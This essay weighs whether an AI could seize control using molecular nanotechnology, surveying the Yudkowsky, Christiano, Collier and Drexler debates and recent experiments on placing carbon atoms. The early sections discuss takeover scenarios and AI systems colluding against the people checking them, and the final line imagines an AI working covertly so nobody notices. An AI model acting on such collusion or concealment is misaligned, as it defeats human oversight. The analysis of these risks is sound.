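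Another commenter said this misstated the original claim. Alice claims there is a saboteur on board. She mentions the boilers as one possibility when people ask how anyone could sabotage a ship, so finding the boilers sound is little evidence against a saboteur. The first side answered that if Alice picked her ten clearest examples and all ten failed, everyone would doubt her, so one failure should be at least some evidence against her claim.

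A little arithmetic shows how both sides could be right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the nanotechnology plan would work, and that the other plans succeed or fail independently of it. If someone gives the other plans together a 75% chance, ruling out nanotechnology makes a real difference:

- Before: 1 − (0.40 × 0.25) = 90%
- After: 75%

If someone gives the other plans a 99% chance, it makes almost none:

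- Before: 1 − (0.40 × 0.01) = 99.6%
- After: 99%

Yudkowsky is clearly closer to the second case. But the plans may not be independent, so it matters why the first one fails. If diamond is an awkward material, that is little evidence against engineered diseases or robots. But if an AI cannot build molecular machines quickly because experiments take time, the same delay could affect every plan that involves inventing something new.

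Christiano thought the scenario put events in the wrong order. By the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, he wrote, earlier systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. Developers train AI systems to do impressive things, so before any system could design molecular machines, others would have done things almost as impressive. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time. As Collier points out, AI has spent years between those levels, which fits Christiano's picture better.

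This is only partly reassuring, because Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity. Sable takes over in one of the boring ways he describes. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, also points out that in the book, Sable cannot improve itself much until well after people have lost control, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument doesn't need a sudden leap. Collier still thinks it does, because if AI improves gradually, people will have more than one chance to learn how to control it, and it becomes much harder to be certain that they will fail.

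Her argument is stronger. An AI could take over without nanotechnology, but it would probably need more time and more human help, both of which would give people more chances to notice. Yudkowsky's confident claim that people will get one try and no warning depends on either molecular machines or something else that works as quickly.

Drexler disagrees with Yudkowsky about AI, not about nanomachines. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people should base their picture of superintelligence on existing AI systems, because the older picture dated from when people could only extrapolate from human minds. He joked that people could once talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that now the reverse was true.

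Drexler expects superhuman ability to come from many systems that each do a limited job, including improving AI. Together they could design something as complicated as a nanofactory, but no single system would need long-term plans of its own. In 2022 he added that people could use several superintelligent systems to check each other's work, as long as they kept the systems different and separate enough to make collusion difficult.

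Yudkowsky answers in *AGI Ruin* that this stops working once the systems are smart enough to predict each other's behavior, because they could then cooperate against the people using them. Someone might also build a single AI with long-term goals because it would be useful. Drexler argues that people don't need such an AI to get the benefits of superintelligence, and that the other systems could help them defend themselves if someone built one anyway.

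## Could such machines be built, and could an AI build them quickly?

Yudkowsky thinks molecular machines could outdo bacteria as airplanes outdo birds. His reason, which he has given for about fifteen years, is that proteins are held together by weak forces rather than by strong covalent bonds, in which two atoms share electrons. In 2023 several people with more training in the subject told him this was bad chemistry.

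### Proteins, bone and diamond

One of them was the computational physicist who disliked the phrase "diamondoid bacteria." A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds. The chain folds, and a mixture of forces holds the folds in place. Many are hydrogen bonds, in which a hydrogen atom in one part of the protein attracts an atom in another, but some are covalent bonds between sulfur atoms. Breaking a typical covalent bond takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, while breaking a hydrogen bond takes about 10. The van der Waals forces that Yudkowsky usually mentioned are weaker still. He was right that the folds are the weak part, but wrong to say that proteins have van der Waals forces instead of covalent bonds.

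Yudkowsky replied that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape are no stronger than the tape. He wanted to explain to the public why a diamond blade cuts skin, and he thought "static cling" was a fair picture of what keeps a protein in shape. A protein engineer in the discussion called the picture obviously incorrect factually, but still thought it was a good analogy.

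The weakest-link rule fails when enough weak bonds act together. An organic chemist gave the example of collagen, the protein in tendons. A long strand pulled from its bundle snaps before it slides free, because the thousands of hydrogen bonds along its length are together stronger than its single covalent chain.

The blogger bhauth, who writes about chemistry and biology, added that "strength" can mean several things. Bone resists crushing better than wood, but many woods resist pulling better than bone. Diamond is extremely hard, yet a hammer can shatter it. In large objects, how cracks spread usually matters more than the strength of the chemical bonds. A commenter answered that very small machines could arrange a material to stop cracks, as spiders do when they make silk, and that bond strength would then limit how strong the material could be.

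The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a more careful claim, that living things are far from the theoretical limits of strength and energy efficiency. None of these objections refutes that. But a stronger material is useful only if the machine can make it, and strong bonds make the material harder to produce.

### Does precise chemistry need an enzyme?

An enzyme holds molecules with weak forces, helps them react and lets them go. The physicist compared placing carbon atoms with a tool to laying bricks with glue on your gloves, because the tool holds each atom by a covalent bond and has to break that bond to put the atom down.

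bhauth argued, as Smalley had in 2003, that controlled chemistry needs something like an enzyme. Enzymes have to change shape to work, and at ordinary temperatures they shake so much that a rigid arm could not aim one. Diamond is especially difficult. Yudkowsky had written that he saw little reason to think enzymes physically couldn't make it, and that evolution might simply never have found the right combination. bhauth answered that each carbon atom inside a diamond has four carbon neighbors, and that the fourth bond is the problem. Once three bonds have locked the atom in place, only a very reactive intermediate can form the last one, and an enzyme cannot make or control such an intermediate. One reader objected that enzymes join carbon atoms all the time, but after this explanation agreed that diamond would be very hard.

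In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI starts with proteins from a commercial supplier. This is a serious difficulty because proteins normally work in water, while the tools for building diamond need a vacuum. bhauth doubted that a machine the size of a bacterium could keep a vacuum inside, because gas would leak in whenever it took in material. Without liquid, its parts would also stick together. Another reader suggested using both kinds of machine, wet ones to multiply and dry ones to make things that biology can't. That could work in a factory, where large equipment maintains the vacuum, but it does not give the AI a diamond bacterium that works in the open air.

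bhauth's claim about enzymes was too broad, however. A rigid tool in a cold vacuum doesn't need to change shape or survive in water, and researchers had already simulated tools of this kind.

### How things stood in 2023

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 investigation by a physicist, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle started in the early 2000s. The project aimed, in four stages, to place atoms on diamond, build complicated structures, run many tools at once and construct a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory.

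In one of their simulations, a tool carried a pair of carbon atoms down to a diamond surface. The pair bonded easily, but pulling the tool away meant overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts (eV), roughly the strength of a strong chemical bond. A machine could supply that much energy by pulling, but the pair might come away with the tool, which the calculation showed to be the lower-energy result. A tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed in four of five runs, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tool worked every time. The physicist doubted this but admitted not knowing enough about that kind of simulation to judge.

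Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had written a detailed critique of Drexler's ideas in 2004, and his correspondence with Freitas led him to join the project. His team abandoned the diamond experiments after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the diamond surface they needed, and without an image nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. His team then moved to silicon and used a microscope tip to flip atoms back and forth.

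The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. The physicist concluded that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and guessed that at the current rate a nanofactory would take at least 60 years, if one was ever built. A commenter pointed out that two or three private companies were still working on the problem.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since placed the carbon atoms, although on silicon. It employs a large team that includes Freitas and Merkle. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company pay for the work.

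A scanning tunneling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and uses a tiny electric current to map the atoms. Researchers have used such tips to move atoms since 1990, but they often don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup by scattering tall molecules over a silicon surface and holding a flat-ended silicon probe above them. Each molecule acts as a tip that maps the end of the probe, where the researchers build.

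The molecule has three legs, a rigid cage with a germanium atom at the top, and two carbon atoms above that with an iodine cap. A voltage knocked off the cap and exposed a very reactive carbon atom. The researchers then set the voltage to zero and repeatedly moved the probe toward the molecule and back, going 50 trillionths of a meter closer each time, until something changed. When they aimed the carbon at a hydrogen atom on the probe, it nearly always pulled the hydrogen off, driven only by the probe's motion.

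In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule to add carbon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the probe, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond. The carbon bonded to the silicon, and the carbon-germanium bond broke as the probe drew back. The pair of carbon atoms stayed on the probe and bridged the two silicon atoms. The team placed nine pairs in an X. They also added carbon to pairs already in place, making four-carbon chains on silicon that nobody had reported before.

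The molecule was much less predictable on silicon without the hydrogen covering. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They wanted a tool that would pull out silicon every time, and they got one by replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the end of the tool more tightly, and shortening the legs.

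| Researchers | Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrera and colleagues | Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Cowie and colleagues | Place a carbon pair | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Cowie and colleagues | Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Cowie and colleagues | Extend one pair to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Cowie and colleagues | Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
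| Blue and colleagues | Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Blue and colleagues | Remove a silicon atom, new tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Blue and colleagues | Remove a silicon atom, new tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

Smalley doubted that more than a very short list of reactions would work this way. The list is still short, but now includes adding carbon to carbon without enzymes or water. The 60-year guess has also lost much of its basis, since the step that had seemed too hard took less than three more years to achieve on silicon.

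The company has not shown that it can build on diamond, which was the collaboration's original goal. Its largest structures are patterns of a few atoms with no moving parts, and nothing it has made can build anything else or copy itself. Every experiment took place in a vacuum at −196 °C or colder. The researchers made their tools by ordinary chemistry and used up a new molecule for each pair of carbon atoms, whereas Drexler's assembler would have to reload its own tools about a million times a second.

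### How many steps in a row?

A 93% success rate sounds high, but a machine has many parts. If the steps are independent and nobody repairs mistakes, the chance that all of them succeed falls quickly:

- 10 steps: 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%
- 100 steps: 0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07%

Real steps are not quite independent, because a crowded site is harder to work on. On hydrogen-covered silicon, the least reliable of the four steps in a sequence is the last, when a finished chain is already next to the target. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the new carbon sometimes bonds to that chain. At the rates in the table, the whole sequence would succeed about 70% of the time.

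Removing silicon succeeded in all 163 attempts, but the true failure rate could still be almost 2%. At that rate, a hundred steps in a row would succeed only about one time in six.

Drexler's manipulator arm has about four million atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take two million steps. An even chance of getting every step right would require a failure rate of no more than about one in three million per step.

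Error correction makes this much less hopeless. If a check after each step repaired 99% of failures, the failure rate per step would fall from 7% to 0.07%, and all hundred steps would succeed about 93% of the time. With three checks, each repairing 99% of the failures the others miss, all two million steps would succeed about 87% of the time.

Blue and colleagues have tried a simple form of error correction. Their tool sometimes knocked a second silicon atom loose and left it on the surface, and they used another tool to pick it up. Mistakes may be harder to correct in carbon, since bhauth argued that nobody could remove atoms from diamond at low temperature. If so, a machine would have to catch each mistake before building over it.

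Drexler's plan to build in stages offers another solution. A factory could make blocks that each take ten steps, test them, and throw away the ones that failed, about half, so that one bad atom would no longer ruin the whole product. The factory would still need a reliable way to test the blocks and join them.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Human researchers took more than thirty years to get from *Nanosystems* to placing a few carbon atoms on silicon. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI goes from proteins to full molecular nanotechnology in about a week. *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, objects that this leaves out trial and error. Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after researchers sequenced the virus, but it could draw on decades of work on similar vaccines. Inventions with little to build on took much longer. Airplanes took about 27 years to get from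 the Wright brothers' first work to mass production. *Contra EY* concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labor.

These examples are weak evidence for a number as specific as 30 years, because they include time that people spent raising money, finding customers and waiting for other people's inventions. An AI might not have to wait as long. The examples are better evidence that new machines seldom work the first time.

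Whether an AI could find its failures in simulation depends partly on how much computation accurate simulation takes. Quantum mechanics determines how atoms bond, but solving its equations exactly takes far too much computation for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company said in an online debate that the work grows with the third or fourth power of the number of electrons for the faster methods, and with the seventh power for methods accurate enough for these reactions. Doubling the size of the system therefore multiplies the work by 8 or 16 with a faster method and by 128 with an accurate one. The errors in the faster methods are often larger than the energy difference that determines the result.

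In CBN's experiments, the researchers could use theory to choose a promising tool design, but they had to try it to find out how often it worked. In the laboratory, the bond between the tool's germanium and the carbon it carried was usually the one that broke, even though the company's calculations made it very slightly stronger than the silicon–carbon bond (5.200 against 5.139 eV in one paper). Calculation also suggested that replacing the germanium with carbon would make the tool better at removing silicon, and it did.

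AlphaFold is the usual counterexample, because it works without simulating every atom. *Contra EY* pointed out that the 2022 version could not show how a protein binds to other kinds of molecule, but AlphaFold 3 has been able to predict this since 2024. Researchers can also now design proteins that don't exist in nature, as Drexler expected in 1986. But AlphaFold learned from a public collection of measured structures, which now holds hundreds of thousands. No such collection exists for the reactions that would build a diamond machine, so someone would have to make those measurements first.

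In the same debate, one participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but almost no experiments. He gave them about a 40% chance of working out how to build molecular nanotechnology. The company head said they had no chance. He compared the problem to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where thinking longer doesn't help.

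The comparison goes too far, because the scientists already know a great deal from physics about how atoms behave but have no information about the fingers. They might also find a design that works across the whole range of uncertainty, as Drexler tried to do with his margins. But every doubtful reaction would then need a reliable substitute, and no one knows whether each has one.

Yudkowsky's argument allows for an AI that needs some experiments. A superintelligence could learn more from each result than people do, choose the most useful experiment to run next and run thousands at once. It might email a laboratory and ask for a measurement. The company head replied that no laboratory was equipped to do the relevant work. That is less true now that CBN has published its methods, although it keeps the underlying data proprietary.

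Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on one another. Suppose a design needs 100 rounds of testing, each based on the results of the last and each taking a day. The project takes 100 days whether the AI has one laboratory or a thousand. To finish in Yudkowsky's week, the AI could run only seven rounds. Extra laboratories let it test more designs in each round, and greater intelligence might reduce the number of rounds, but neither makes a sample cool faster. Before one of CBN's experiments, the researchers bake a silicon sample at 650 °C for several hours, heat it to 1,200 °C, let it cool, coat it with molecules and chill it almost to absolute zero. If the researchers want a different tool, chemists have to make a new molecule.

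The physicist expected delays like these to slow even a very capable AI. Robots could do much of the work, but someone would first have to build the robotic laboratory without help from nanotechnology. A reader answered that a patient AI could accept a delay of months or even years, as long as nobody noticed what it was doing.
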